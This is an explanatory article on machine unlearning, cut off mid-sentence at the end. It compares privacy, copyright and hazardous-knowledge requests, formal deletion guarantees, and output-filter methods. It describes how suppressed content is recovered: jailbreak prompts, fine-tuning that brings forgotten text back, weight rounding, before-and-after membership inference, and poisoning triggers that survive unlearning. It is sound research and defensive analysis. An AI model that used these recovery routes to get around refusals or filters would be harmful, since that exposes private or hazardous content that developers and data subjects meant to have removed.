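# Honest Compliance or Adversarial Recovery: Which Threat Model Each Use of Machine Unlearning Requires

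## What unlearning is and who might try to undo it

Machine unlearning is a set of techniques that change a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer reflects, or no longer shows, some of what it learned. Most of the early work addressed a problem in privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have a company erase their personal data, but it was unclear what that right meant once the company had trained a model on the data. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) credits Cao and Yang with coining the term "unlearning" in 2015 for systems that could forget given data "completely and quickly". Researchers and policymakers now also propose unlearning for copyrighted books and dangerous knowledge, mostly in large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

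### Why a developer cannot just delete an item

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a fixed procedure for turning text into a prediction of what comes next. During training, software feeds in a passage, compares the predicted next word with the real one, and shifts the parameters slightly to make the real word more likely. It repeats this over an enormous body of text, so each parameter ends up as the sum of many small shifts from unrelated documents. Subtracting the shifts that one document caused would not remove its influence, because the software calculated every later shift from parameters that the document had already changed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes knowledge in these models as distributed and entangled, so that an attempt to change one fact can disturb unrelated ones.

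A clerk can delete a patient's row from a hospital database without changing any other row. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer can delete an item from a training dataset in the same way, but not from a model already trained on it. The developer can, however, train a new model on the remaining data.

Retraining is expensive. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimated that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final training runs for the models it released. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 to estimate that the cost of the most expensive single run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, though the estimates are quite uncertain. Retraining also requires the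 original data, and Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, note that owners of deployed models often no longer have all of it.

The cost of retraining is a weaker objection for a company that retrains on a regular schedule anyway. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) suggests that such a company could collect deletion requests and satisfy them all in the next run. The person who asked would then have to wait, perhaps for most of a year, while the old model stayed in service. Most unlearning researchers look for a faster procedure that starts from the existing model and gets close to the result of retraining at a fraction of the cost.

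### Removal and suppression

The forget set is the training data whose influence the developer wants to remove. The retrained model is trained from scratch without the forget set, and researchers use it as the reference for comparison.

A model retrained without the forget set can often still predict or generate some of what the set contained. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A model trained with that photograph may learn to answer "chair" for it, and retraining without the photograph would change that answer. If the forget set holds a correctly labelled cat instead, retraining changes almost nothing, because the model learns the same thing from the other cats in the data. Bogen and colleagues describe a similar case with text, in which a developer deletes a phone number from the training data and retrains. The new model could still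 generate that number because it has learned a lot about phone numbers in general.

This is why the field needs separate words for two aims. Removal means taking the influence of data out of the model's parameters. Suppression means stopping content from appearing in outputs, whether or not the parameters still encode it. The phone number example shows that removal cannot substitute for suppression. A developer can suppress content by training the model further until it declines certain questions, or by putting a filter between the model and the user, which leaves the parameters unchanged. Bogen and colleagues observe that most of what is called unlearning in generative AI is suppression, and they argue that it cannot substitute for removal.

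### Three requests

Suppose a patient asks a company to delete her treatment records, which it used to train a medical assistant. The company can look up the records under her name, so nobody needs to argue about which files belong in the forget set.

A novelist's request to remove her novel is harder to meet. The developer can probably find the copies of the book, but reviews, study guides and fan sites also quote and retell it. Liu mentions how laborious it would be to find every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models work with). The request is also ambiguous, because she may want her book to have no influence on the model, or she may only want to stop regurgitation, which is output that reproduces training data verbatim or nearly so.

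Suppose a public health agency asks a developer to ensure that a model lacks knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous. This is hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm, chiefly in biology, chemistry and cyber attack. The agency has no list of files to hand over, and the knowledge may come from a combination of ordinary biology texts that the developer has good reason to keep. Someone has to decide where the dangerous part begins, and *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) treats that as a policy choice. Its example is bomb-making, where a developer might block only step-by-step instructions or much of the relevant chemistry as well.

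The patient wants specific examples removed, while the agency wants a whole body of knowledge removed, of which any forget set is only a sample. Triantafillou and colleagues would keep the word "unlearning" for the agency's kind of request and call the patient's kind "untraining". Yoon and colleagues propose nearly the opposite, reserving "machine unlearning" for the removal of a precisely specified forget set and giving everything else another name. Until researchers agree on the terms, readers can't tell from a claim that a model has "unlearned" something which of these the developer attempted.

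### The parts of a threat model

Whether a request has succeeded depends on who checks and how hard they try. Security researchers describe this in a threat model, a statement of who might try to defeat a measure, what they want, what access they have and what resources they have. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly sorts attacks on machine-learning systems by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

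Those who might try to undo unlearning include thieves, journalists, rival companies and the novelist's own lawyer. One may want only to learn whether the company trained on a particular record, another to recover a full chapter word for word, and a third to get working help with a dangerous task. Their access is broadly either black-box, which allows only queries and answers, or white-box, which includes the model's weights. Their budget is the queries, computation and data available to them. The corresponding measure of how well an unlearned model holds up is the recovery cost, meaning the data, computation or queries needed to bring the content back to a stated level.

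*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) has a threat model of this kind, in which an attacker wants to know whether a given record was in the training data. The attacker can send inputs to both the original model and the model after the deletion, and receives the probabilities that each assigns to the possible answers. The attacker also has a separate dataset, which may differ in make-up from the training data. However, the attacker doesn't know the internal design of the models or the unlearning method, and can't plant data in the training set and later ask for its deletion. A method that passed a test under these conditions might fail if any one of them changed.

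The two broad threat models that matter most are honest compliance and adversarial recovery. In honest compliance, the developer sincerely carries out the deletion and nobody tries to recover the content. In adversarial recovery, someone will try to recover it.

### The ladder of access

An **ordinary user** asks a chatbot normal questions. This person isn't trying to get anything from the forget set but may still run into it, for instance when they ask for a summary and the chatbot returns whole paragraphs of the novel.

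A **determined prompter** has the same black-box access and differs only in purpose and patience. They may attempt extraction, which means deliberately obtaining training data from a model. The usual tool is a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model produce what its training or filters would otherwise block. Software can search for such prompts automatically. Shankar and colleagues judge that suppression is enough against casual attempts at this level but not against someone who searches systematically.

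The **customer of a fine-tuning service** can train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which no prompt can do. A provider may sell this service without handing over the weights. Fine-tuning makes relearning possible, in which the added training brings back content an unlearned model had stopped showing. *FIT to Forget* (2026) assumes roughly this type of attacker, who poses as a normal user, obtains some auxiliary data and fine-tunes the unlearned model on it.

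A **holder of the weights** has white-box access. The holder may be anyone who downloads an openly released model, a thief, or an employee of the developer. No provider monitors their use of the model, and the developer's external filters no longer apply because they were never part of the weights. The holder can fine-tune the model, inspect its internal workings, or compress it by rounding its weights to fewer digits. *FIT to Forget* lists this rounding as a separate attack because it can erase the small differences that unlearning made.

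The **observer of the model both before and after unlearning** can compare the two. The aim is usually membership inference, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) reports that querying both models yields more information than querying either alone, and the attack it demonstrates exposes people whose data stayed in the training set and who had not requested any removal. This observer may have only black-box access, so the top rung does not include all the powers of the one below it. It is also unclear how many such observers exist. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that compliance normally requires the developer to take the old model offline at once, which leaves outsiders nothing to compare. That holds when only the developer hosts the model, but not when the weights were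 openly released and people still have copies of the earlier version, or when someone saved the old model's answers.

Shankar and colleagues note that most published evaluations of unlearning in language models assume black-box conditions. A reported success is therefore usually evidence that unlearning holds against the ordinary user and, if the testers were thorough, against the determined prompter.

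### The poem

In a hypothetical case, a poet asks a developer to make its chatbot forget one of her poems, and the developer trains the model to refuse requests for it. When she types the first line and asks for the rest, the chatbot refuses. Her lawyer tries two hundred other wordings, and none of them produces any of the text. Both conclude that the model has forgotten the poem.

A customer then fine-tunes the same model for an hour on a few dozen poems by other people, each paired with a request to recite it. When the customer asks for the missing poem, the model now produces it word for word. None of the customer's examples contained the poem, so the words must have come from the model's parameters, which means the developer had suppressed the poem without removing it.

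If the customer's examples had included the poem, the model's recital of it afterwards would prove only that a model can learn a poem. The fair check is to give the retrained model, which never saw the poem, the same hour of training. If that model also recites the poem, the first model's recital is not evidence that unlearning left any trace of the poem.

Cases like this one also occur in practice. Yoon and colleagues cite earlier work in which small amounts of fine-tuning revealed information that developers had assumed forgotten, and *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) cites a separate finding that apparently forgotten behaviour can "sometimes be rapidly restored". Neither remark indicates how often this happens or how much effort it takes. Someone who kept the old chatbot's answers can also learn from the refusal itself. The old model recited the poem and the new one declines, which strongly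 suggests that somebody asked for the poem to be deleted.

### Four views of forgetting

Researchers disagree about which of these observers should decide whether unlearning has worked. Yoon and colleagues hold that an unlearned model should match one that never saw the data, so the poem's absence from the screen is irrelevant. Alkhatib and colleagues would judge the model by its outputs in use, and ask for a statistical guarantee on how often unwanted content appears. A third view is that the content should resist deliberate attempts to recover it by people with a stated level of access and budget. A fourth is that each use needs its own standard, but its supporters disagree on what the standards should be. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, think suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge and that privacy law may demand removal, whereas Shankar and colleagues set the strictest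 requirement for hazardous knowledge and accept suppression for copyright.

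## View one: the model should match one that never saw the data

Retraining equivalence requires an unlearned model to be indistinguishable, exactly or nearly, from one retrained without the deleted data. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) arrived at this standard in *Making AI Forget You* after one of them received an email from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records on half a million people. The email told researchers that some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted their data used, but researchers had already trained thousands of models on the data. Ginart and colleagues proposed that when one of n patients withdraws, the developer should update the model so that it looks as if it had been trained on the other n − 1 alone.

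### The case for retraining equivalence

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for this standard, arguing that anything else is hard to specify. If a developer wants a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether the model may still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. A request to forget Stephen King could cover the facts of his life, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the adaptations. Two developers could interpret the same request differently and both report success. A developer who has a forget set doesn't need to make these choices.

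The retrained model is also a fixed target, and an unlearned model can score too low as well as too high on questions about the forget set. Many evaluations treat a lower score as better forgetting, so a model that refuses every question does best. But a retrained model would still answer some of the questions correctly, so a model that refuses them all doesn't match it. Yoon and colleagues don't count such refusals as unlearning, however useful they may be.

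Their best argument concerns derived capabilities, abilities that a model gained from the forget set and can use well beyond its examples. In their main case, a developer trains a model on worked mathematical solutions from another company's model without that company's permission. The new model becomes better at mathematics in general, and the developer later has to make it unlearn the solutions. If the developer only stops the model from answering the questions in that dataset, the model keeps most of what it gained from the unauthorised data. Retraining equivalence requires the model to lose whatever part of the improvement a retrained model would lack.

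Data poisoning is a similar case. An attacker plants a few examples in the training data so that, for instance, a certain phrase triggers harmful behaviour. The victim cares whether the phrase still triggers that behaviour, not whether the model can recite the planted examples. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which the forget set contained only poisoned examples. Existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the planted behaviour, across several kinds of attack and several model designs.

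Yoon and colleagues accept that the result may be a less capable model. If a method deliberately preserves an ability that came from the forget set, they would call it suppression or editing. But a developer who tests a model's mathematics can't tell how much of that ability came from the disputed solutions without a comparison model that never saw them.

### Exact unlearning

Let D be the training data, F the forget set, and R everything in D that is not in F. Training usually starts from random parameters and reads the data in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. "The retrained model" is therefore a range of possible models, some more probable than others.

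Write Θ_R for the model that comes out of training on R, and Θ′ for the model that comes out of the unlearning procedure, which starts from a model trained on all of D. Unlearning is exact if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] = Pr[Θ_R ∈ S].

The left side is the probability that the unlearned model falls in S, and the right side is the same probability for the retrained model. For example, S might be the set of models that complete a certain poem when given its first line. If 3% of retraining runs would produce such a model, then 3% of unlearning runs must too. The equation doesn't require the unlearned model to have the same weights as any particular retrained model, since two retrained models wouldn't have the same weights either.

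Ginart and colleagues wrote this definition for one deleted item at a time, and Yoon and colleagues stated it for any forget set. Retraining from scratch always satisfies it, so the only problem is to find a method that takes less computation. This is easy for some simple models. A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps its training examples and labels a new item by looking up the most similar ones, so deleting an example from storage deletes it from the model.

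Ginart and colleagues studied a less obvious case, k-means clustering, which sorts data points into k groups around k centres. They rounded each centre to a point on a coarse grid. Removing one data point from a large group barely moves the group's centre, so the rounded centre usually stays where it was. When a deletion request arrives, their software checks whether the deletion would change any rounded centre and retrains only if it would. Across six datasets, their two algorithms were on average more than 100 times faster than the standard method and produced clusters of similar quality.

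Exact unlearning is different from privacy and does not protect the people whose data remains. Ginart and colleagues point out that a system that publishes its whole dataset could still satisfy the definition, as long as it publishes the dataset without the deleted item after the deletion.

### Approximate unlearning and the meaning of ε

Exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models, so most theoretical work allows a small difference. Ginart and colleagues suggested the relaxation, and Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, developed a version of it that they call certified removal. Sekhari, Acharya, Kamath and Suresh (2021) belong to the same line of theory with *Remember What You Want to Forget*, which *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) cites. In the usual form, Θ′ and Θ_R are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every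 set S of possible models,

Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ, and

Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] + δ.

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) are small numbers the developer chooses. When both are zero, the two lines reduce to exact unlearning. The first line prevents the unlearning procedure from often producing models that retraining would rarely produce, such as one that recites the poem. The second line prevents the reverse, where the procedure rarely produces models that retraining would often produce, as happens when a developer trains a model to refuse everything.

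To see what ε means in practice, take δ = 0 and suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to hand an observer an unlearned model or a retrained one. Before she looks, the odds are 1 to 1. Whatever she finds, the two lines limit how much more probable that finding is under one explanation than under the other, and the limit is a factor of e^ε. Her odds after looking are therefore at most e^ε to 1, so the probability that she guesses correctly is at most

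e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

At ε = 1 this is 2.718/3.718, or 73%. At ε = 0.1 it is 52.5%, barely better than a coin flip. At ε = 5 it is over 99%, so a proof with an ε that large guarantees almost nothing. The guarantee also doesn't remove any suspicion the observer already had. If she was 90% sure that the model was an unlearned one, at ε = 1 she can become at most 96% sure.

Guo and colleagues describe δ as an upper limit on the probability that the ε bound fails. It has to be very small. A developer who retrains faithfully 99% of the time and otherwise leaves the original model in place would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, but would ignore about 100 of 10,000 requests.

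S can be any set of models, so the guarantee holds for any test an observer might run. She can query the model, read its weights, or fine-tune it on other people's poems and see whether the missing poem comes back. If δ is 0, ε is 1 and her attack succeeds against 1% of retrained models, it can succeed against at most 2.7% of unlearned ones. Such a proof therefore covers much of adversarial recovery, including relearning by someone who holds the weights, but it doesn't help where the retrained model would produce the content anyway.

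The definition comes from differential privacy, a standard under which the result of an analysis must be nearly the same whether or not any one person's data went into it. Guo and colleagues note that a model trained with differential privacy already satisfies certified removal, so the developer need not do anything when someone requests deletion. But most such models are significantly less accurate. Certified removal is a weaker requirement, since the model may depend heavily on a person's data until that person asks for it to be deleted.

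### What the observer is allowed to see

These definitions compare two models, but a developer may keep more than the model it releases. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) presents an unlearning method where this matters. After each deletion, the developer trains the current model for a few more steps on the remaining data, which brings it close to the best model for that data. The developer then adds random noise to every parameter and publishes the noisy version. The noise hides the small difference between the updated parameters and those that full retraining would have produced.

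The developer would like to keep the version without noise, which Neel and colleagues call a secret state, because it is a better starting point for the next deletion request. Under their basic definition, only the published model has to be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from a published retrained model, so the secret state may still carry traces of deleted people's data. They call unlearning "perfect" if everything the developer saves has to meet the standard.

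The basic guarantee holds against someone who downloads the published model and inspects every weight, but not against a thief who copies the developer's servers or an employee with access to them. All three have the weights, so a reader can't tell from "white-box access" alone which guarantee is sufficient. For the simplest class of models, Neel and colleagues achieve perfect unlearning with slightly more computation per request. When the condition that defines that class doesn't hold, their method has to keep a secret state.

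Neither version protects against an observer who has the model from before and after the deletion, even if the developer retrains from scratch. Neel and colleagues explain that ordinary deletion guarantees apply to a single model and do not limit what someone can learn from two.

Their own method does limit this, because the developer adds fresh noise to each release. Together, the two models satisfy differential privacy with parameters 2ε and 2δ. At ε = 0.1, ignoring δ, someone who compares the models to guess whether a person was ever in the data would be right at most 55% of the time.

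### Deletion-compliance

A company that receives a deletion request usually has databases, indexes and records of past exchanges as well as a model. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) extended the comparison to the whole system. In its definition, X is the company that collects data, Y is the person who asks for deletion, and Z is the environment, meaning all other users and anyone who might be trying to find something out.

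They compare two worlds. In the real world, Y gives data to X and later asks X to delete it. In the ideal world, Y never contacts X at all. Let state_X be the contents of X's memory at the end, and view_Z everything that Z sent, received or observed. X is deletion-compliant if, for every test D that takes these two things and outputs 1 or 0,

| Pr[D(state_X, view_Z) = 1 in the real world] − Pr[D(state_X, view_Z) = 1 in the ideal world] |

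is negligible. The test may use unlimited computing power.

This standard is demanding even for a company that uses no machine learning. If a server stores files one after another and erases one, the remaining gap may reveal how large the file was and perhaps whose it was. Garg and colleagues recommend storing data in "history-independent" structures, whose layout depends only on the current contents. Under this standard, the company also can't pass a person's data to outsiders, because it couldn't later take the data back. Garg and colleagues offer a weaker version of the definition for companies that share data and make reasonable efforts to forward deletion requests.

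The definition assumes that X, the company, is honest. Garg and colleagues want to help a company that sincerely intends to forget data check whether its procedures work. They don't try to give it a way to prove deletion to a user, which they note is impossible in general because a dishonest company could keep a secret copy. Y, the user requesting deletion, must also be honest, which means following the deletion procedure and asking for the deletion of all of Y's own data and nobody else's. Z may break any rule and may even tell Y what to submit.

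Y is also not allowed to send anything to Z or leave traces elsewhere in the system. Garg and colleagues illustrate why with a site that assigns each user a pseudonym computed from their real name. Someone registers under her real name, opens a second account with the pseudonym as its name, and then asks the site to delete the first account. The second account still encodes her real name, and the site's operators have no practical way of knowing this.

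Deletion-compliance therefore combines the two broad threat models. The company complies honestly, but an outsider may be hostile and may eventually see the company's memory.

Under Garg and colleagues' definition, no outside observer may be able to tell that the deleted data was ever there. Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, object that this combines two separate requirements, deletion and privacy. A public message board could never comply, because other people read posts before their authors delete them. Godin and Lamontagne propose a definition of deletion without any privacy requirement, which history-independent storage satisfies. They show that adding a strong privacy requirement makes it equivalent to the original. Their definition seems better suited to services that exist to show users' data to others, but it would not protect a patient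 who wants to hide that she was ever treated.

### Why the proofs stop short of large language models

Most of the proofs rely on convexity. Training searches for the parameters that give the lowest loss, which is a measure of the model's error. If the loss is strongly convex, a graph of it looks like a bowl with a single lowest point and sides that curve upward at some minimum rate, m. Let L be the most that the loss on one example can change when the parameters move by one unit, and n the number of training examples. Neel and colleagues prove that adding or removing one example moves the lowest point by at most

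2L / (mn).

With L = 1, m = 0.01 and a million examples, that distance is at most 0.0002. So the developer knows that the new lowest point is very near the old one and that a few more training steps will bring the model close to it.

The developer also knows how much noise to add. Let Δ be the greatest possible distance between the points that unlearning and retraining reach before the noise, and σ the standard deviation of the noise on each parameter. The guarantee then holds with

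ε = Δ²/(2σ²) + (Δ/σ) · √(2 ln(1/δ)).

If δ is one in a million and σ is ten times Δ, then ε is about 0.53, and an observer can tell the models apart at most 63% of the time. Doubling the noise lowers this to 57% but also makes the model less accurate. The loss of accuracy grows with the number of parameters, because each receives its own noise.

The loss of a neural network has many valleys, and removing one example could send training into a distant one. The formula for the greatest distance therefore no longer applies, so the developer doesn't know how much noise is enough. Neel and colleagues can make a convex loss strongly convex by adding a term to it, which reduces accuracy somewhat, but this doesn't help when the loss has many valleys.

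The size of a language model also rules out some methods. Guo and colleagues remove an example by using the curvature of the loss to estimate where its minimum will move. For a linear model fitted by least squares, the estimate is exact and needs no noise. For other linear models it leaves a small error, which they hide by adding random noise to the training loss, and the worst-case error grows in proportion to the number of deletions. The calculation uses a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter, so a model with a thousand parameters needs a million entries and a language model with a billion parameters would need 10^18. Inverting the larger matrix would take on the order of 10^27 operations.

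Alkhatib and colleagues list methods with proofs for some non-convex models too. One, by Koloskova and colleagues, limits the size of each training step and of the parameters, then trains further on the retained data. Alkhatib and colleagues also describe SISA, from Bourtoule and colleagues, which splits the training data into shards and trains a small model on each. A deletion then requires retraining only the affected model, which is about a twentieth of the work if there are 20 equal shards.

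Alkhatib and colleagues class SISA as exact, but Neel and colleagues consider its criterion weaker than their own because it requires only that retraining could have produced the resulting model. Developers have to plan for SISA before training begins, so it can't help with a language model that already exists.

For large language models, developers mostly use methods without a proof. The simplest is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set, shifting the parameters to make its text less likely. Negative preference optimisation has the same aim. Other methods remove selected neurons or train only a small add-on to the model. Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation as suppression. Both lower the probability of the text without checking what probability a retrained model would have given it, so they can easily lower it too far.

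Without a proof, the evidence has to come from comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one. TOFU, a benchmark for unlearning in language models, measures the probability each model assigns to the correct answer to a question relative to some wrong answers, then applies a statistical test to see whether the two models' results differ. Yoon and colleagues approve of this design but criticize several later researchers for using TOFU without the retrained model and counting only failures to reproduce the answers. Even with the retrained model, a match on one statistic is much weaker evidence than a guarantee for every set S.

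Alkhatib and colleagues see this reliance on retraining as self-defeating, since unlearning was supposed to avoid retraining. Yoon and colleagues reply that a standard can be right even when it is hard to meet, and that an easier standard should have a different name. They would accept a substitute for the retrained model if the developer states what it is. If the forget set was used only in fine-tuning, the developer can redo the fine-tuning without it or use a copy of the model saved just before fine-tuning. The developer can also run the comparison on a smaller model.

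These substitutes are reasonable for data added late in training. They are less convincing for a document in a very large model's original training data, because the only practical comparison may be with a model of a different size.

### Closeness in parameters and closeness in behaviour

Alkhatib and colleagues also argue that a close match in parameters is worth little in itself, because two models with nearly the same parameters can behave very differently. Their simplest example is a model that computes a · b · x from an input x, where a and b are the parameters. If a is 1,000, increasing b from 1 to 1.01 raises the output for x = 1 from 1,000 to 1,010.

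They tested the same idea on five image classifiers by reversing the sign of randomly chosen weights in the first layer, keeping the total change to at most 2% of the overall size of the model's parameters. Accuracy fell by 12 to 82 percentage points, and in the worst case the model changed its answer on 99% of the images. They deliberately damaged a layer that all the later ones depend on, so the result is evidence of what a small change can do, but not of what unlearning methods usually do. They also cite work by Golatkar and colleagues on the opposite case, where large networks with very different weights give the same outputs on every test item.

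The objection holds against measuring unlearning by the straight-line distance between two models' parameters. Guo and colleagues had already rejected that measure for another reason. They describe a linear model in which one weight is zero unless a certain example was in the training data. If an unlearning method shrinks that weight to a tiny nonzero value, the model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who looks at the weight can tell that the example was there.

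However, (ε, δ)-indistinguishability compares probabilities, not straight-line distances. Because a model's answers to given prompts depend on its parameters and on chance, if unlearning and retraining produce every set of parameters with nearly the same probability, they also produce every kind of behaviour with nearly the same probability. Alkhatib and colleagues state the (ε, δ) definition but argue mainly from distance.

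Their one test of a certified method compares an unlearned model with a retrained one, using maps of which parts of a photograph influenced each classifier. The two maps look clearly different, but two models retrained from different random starting points might also produce different maps, so a single pair is weak evidence of whether the probabilities differ.

Yoon and colleagues also let developers define the distance over behaviour directly. A developer would choose a range of prompts and a rule for sampling answers, then compare the unlearned model's answers with the retrained model's. This definition answers the objection, and a developer can estimate the distance for a language model if a retrained model or a good substitute exists.

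It also loses some of the original definition's strength. Two models that match closely on the chosen prompts may still respond differently to a jailbreak outside those prompts, or behave differently after a customer fine-tunes them. Yoon and colleagues therefore recommend a further test, like the one in the poem example, in which the developer fine-tunes both models in the same way.

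## View two: the content should stop appearing in ordinary use

Alkhatib and colleagues would measure how often a deployed system produces the unwanted content, instead of comparing the system with a retrained model. A model that never trained on a person's data may still reveal private facts about her. They think she should prefer a model that did train on her data but has a certified limit on how often it reveals such facts.

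### The case for measuring outputs

Much of the harm that prompts unlearning requests happens when somebody sees the content. The patient suffers when an acquaintance asks the medical assistant about her and reads her diagnosis. The novelist may lose a sale when a reader gets a chapter for free. Neither the patient nor the novelist can see the model's weights, and even an expert with access to them would struggle to predict the model's output from the weights alone.

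Retraining doesn't reliably prevent this harm. Bogen and colleagues describe a developer who deletes one person's data and retrains the model. A user then enters that person's address and other public details in a prompt, and the model combines them with what it learned from similar people to reveal the person's health status. Retraining equivalence requires nothing more of the developer.

Alkhatib and colleagues found a similar problem in CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on photographs with Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. When they asked it for SpongeBob SquarePants, it drew a recognisable SpongeBob. Bogen and colleagues got Mickey Mouse from the same model and attribute this to personal photographs from places like Disney World. Removing unlicensed images could not have prevented either picture, because the training data contained none.

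*Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to examine outputs. A generative model can express the same thing in many ways, so content may survive in paraphrases and associations after the exact text is gone.

A developer can also measure an output rate and explain it to a user. A patient can understand "at most 1% of answers about you will contain private information" much more easily than "ε = 0.1". Anyone with suitable test prompts can check the claim without seeing the training data or the weights.

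Bogen and colleagues are more cautious. They think the people involved often want suppression, and that reasonable but imperfect efforts may be enough in some legal settings. Similarly, the EU's highest court in 2019 required Google to hide certain search results but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. But Bogen and colleagues also point out that if a company used a patient's records without her consent, she can object even if the model never mentions her.

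### How developers suppress content

Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation change the weights to make the forgotten text less probable. A language model produces a line of text one word or word fragment at a time, so the line's probability is the product of its parts' probabilities. If a model gives each word in a ten-word line of the poem a 99% chance and picks words according to these probabilities, it will recite the line about 90% of the time. If the developer cuts each chance to 30%, the model will recite the line about once in 170,000 attempts. But a user who types the first seven words needs only the last three, which the model will supply about once in 37 attempts. How well this suppression works therefore depends heavily on the prompt.

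Refusal training also changes the weights. The developer trains the model to answer prompts about the forbidden subject with "I don't know", or shows it two answers and trains it to prefer the refusal. The model then has to apply the refusal to prompts it hasn't seen. According to Yoon and colleagues, paraphrases, other languages and questions that mix several subjects often recover content that developers assumed the model had forgotten. The model may also decline harmless questions about other poems.

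A system prompt is text that the developer writes and the software adds to every conversation, such as an instruction never to quote the poem. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and takes minutes to write, but Bogen and colleagues consider such instructions imprecise and warn that they may not work.

Filters leave the weights unchanged too. An input filter checks the user's prompt and can stop it from reaching the model, while an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Either may be a list of phrases or another trained model. An input filter can catch a request for the poem by name, but only an output filter can catch the poem when it appears in the answer to an innocent question.

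An output filter has to recognise the content it blocks, so its operator may need to keep information about that content. For the patient, this could mean keeping the name and diagnosis she asked the company to delete. Bogen and colleagues mention that Facebook once asked people to upload intimate images of themselves so that it could find and remove copies.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and system prompt, but refusal training still works until someone fine-tunes the model.

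### How an output guarantee works

The developer starts by choosing a forbidden event. For the poem, this might be an answer that contains eight consecutive words from it, which software can check. For the patient, it might be an answer that states or implies her diagnosis, which a person would have to judge. Alkhatib and colleagues consider this choice an advantage because the developer has to say openly which harm the guarantee covers.

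Next, the developer collects calibration prompts, a random sample of the prompts the system will receive in use. They must be held out, meaning nobody used them to train the model or build the filter. Otherwise the system might do well only because its developers had prepared it for those prompts.

The developer then runs the system on the calibration prompts and counts how often the forbidden event occurs. Let p be the true probability of the event on a new prompt, and n the number of independent calibration prompts. The probability of seeing no leak at all in the sample is

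(1 − p)^n.

If the leak rate p were 0.3%, a sample of 1,000 prompts would produce no leaks only 5% of the time. So after 1,000 prompts without a leak, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that p is below 0.3%. To claim a rate below one in 100,000 with the same confidence, the developer needs about 300,000 prompts without a leak.

If the system leaks too often, the developer can make the filter stricter and test again. But a developer who tries fifty settings on the same prompts may find one that passes by luck. Alkhatib and colleagues recommend a statistical method called learn-then-test, which corrects for the number of settings tried. This procedure assumes that new prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts, but it assumes nothing about how the model works.

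Alkhatib and colleagues also want the model to stay useful on everything else. In their definition, a = 1 if an answer passes some chosen test and a = 0 if it fails. The model has to satisfy

Pr[a = 1] ≥ 1 − α on prompts about retained material, and

Pr[a = 0] ≥ β on prompts about the forget set.

If the test is whether an answer is correct, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.99, the model must answer at least 95% of the retained prompts correctly and fail on at least 99% of the prompts about the forget set. The definition doesn't work as written when the test is for leaks. If an answer passes by revealing nothing private, the second line requires the model to reveal something private on at least 99% of prompts about the forget set. A developer can fix this by using a different test for each kind of prompt.

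Under the definition, the developer can meet these targets with a filter, a change to the weights, or both. Alkhatib and colleagues therefore distinguish "output control" from suppression by filters and refusals alone.

### A working example

*Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Google that offers a guarantee of this type without changing any weights. One language model drafts an answer, and a second, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 10 for how well it avoids the forgotten subject. If the score is too low, the first model tries again with the verifier's feedback.

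In one test, the system had to avoid revealing anything about J. K. Rowling and was asked when the first Harry Potter book came out. Its first draft gave the exact day. The verifier did not accept an answer until the 21st attempt, and that answer still placed the book in the second half of the 1990s.

To calibrate the limit on attempts, the researchers run the system on held-out prompts, record how many attempts each one needs, and choose a limit high enough for about 90% of them. A new prompt from the same source then has at least a 90% chance of getting an acceptable answer within the limit. If every draft up to the limit fails the test, the system still shows the user the highest-scoring one.

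Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tried this on questions about 200 well-known subjects, on 100 subjects with Wikipedia pages, and on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The share of acceptable answers was close to or above the target in every setting. They report up to 93% fewer errors, but in the abstract they compare the system with the best earlier methods, and in the conclusion they compare it with the unmodified model. For the first two sets of questions, Gemini 3 Pro both served as the verifier and graded the final answers, so any kind of leak it tends to overlook would count as a success.

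Their target allowed a failure on 10% of prompts, which is 10,000 times looser than one in 100,000. The stricter target would need at least 99,999 calibration prompts and a far more accurate verifier. If the verifier misjudges an answer with probability ε, and its errors don't depend on the answer, the guarantee falls from 1 − α to

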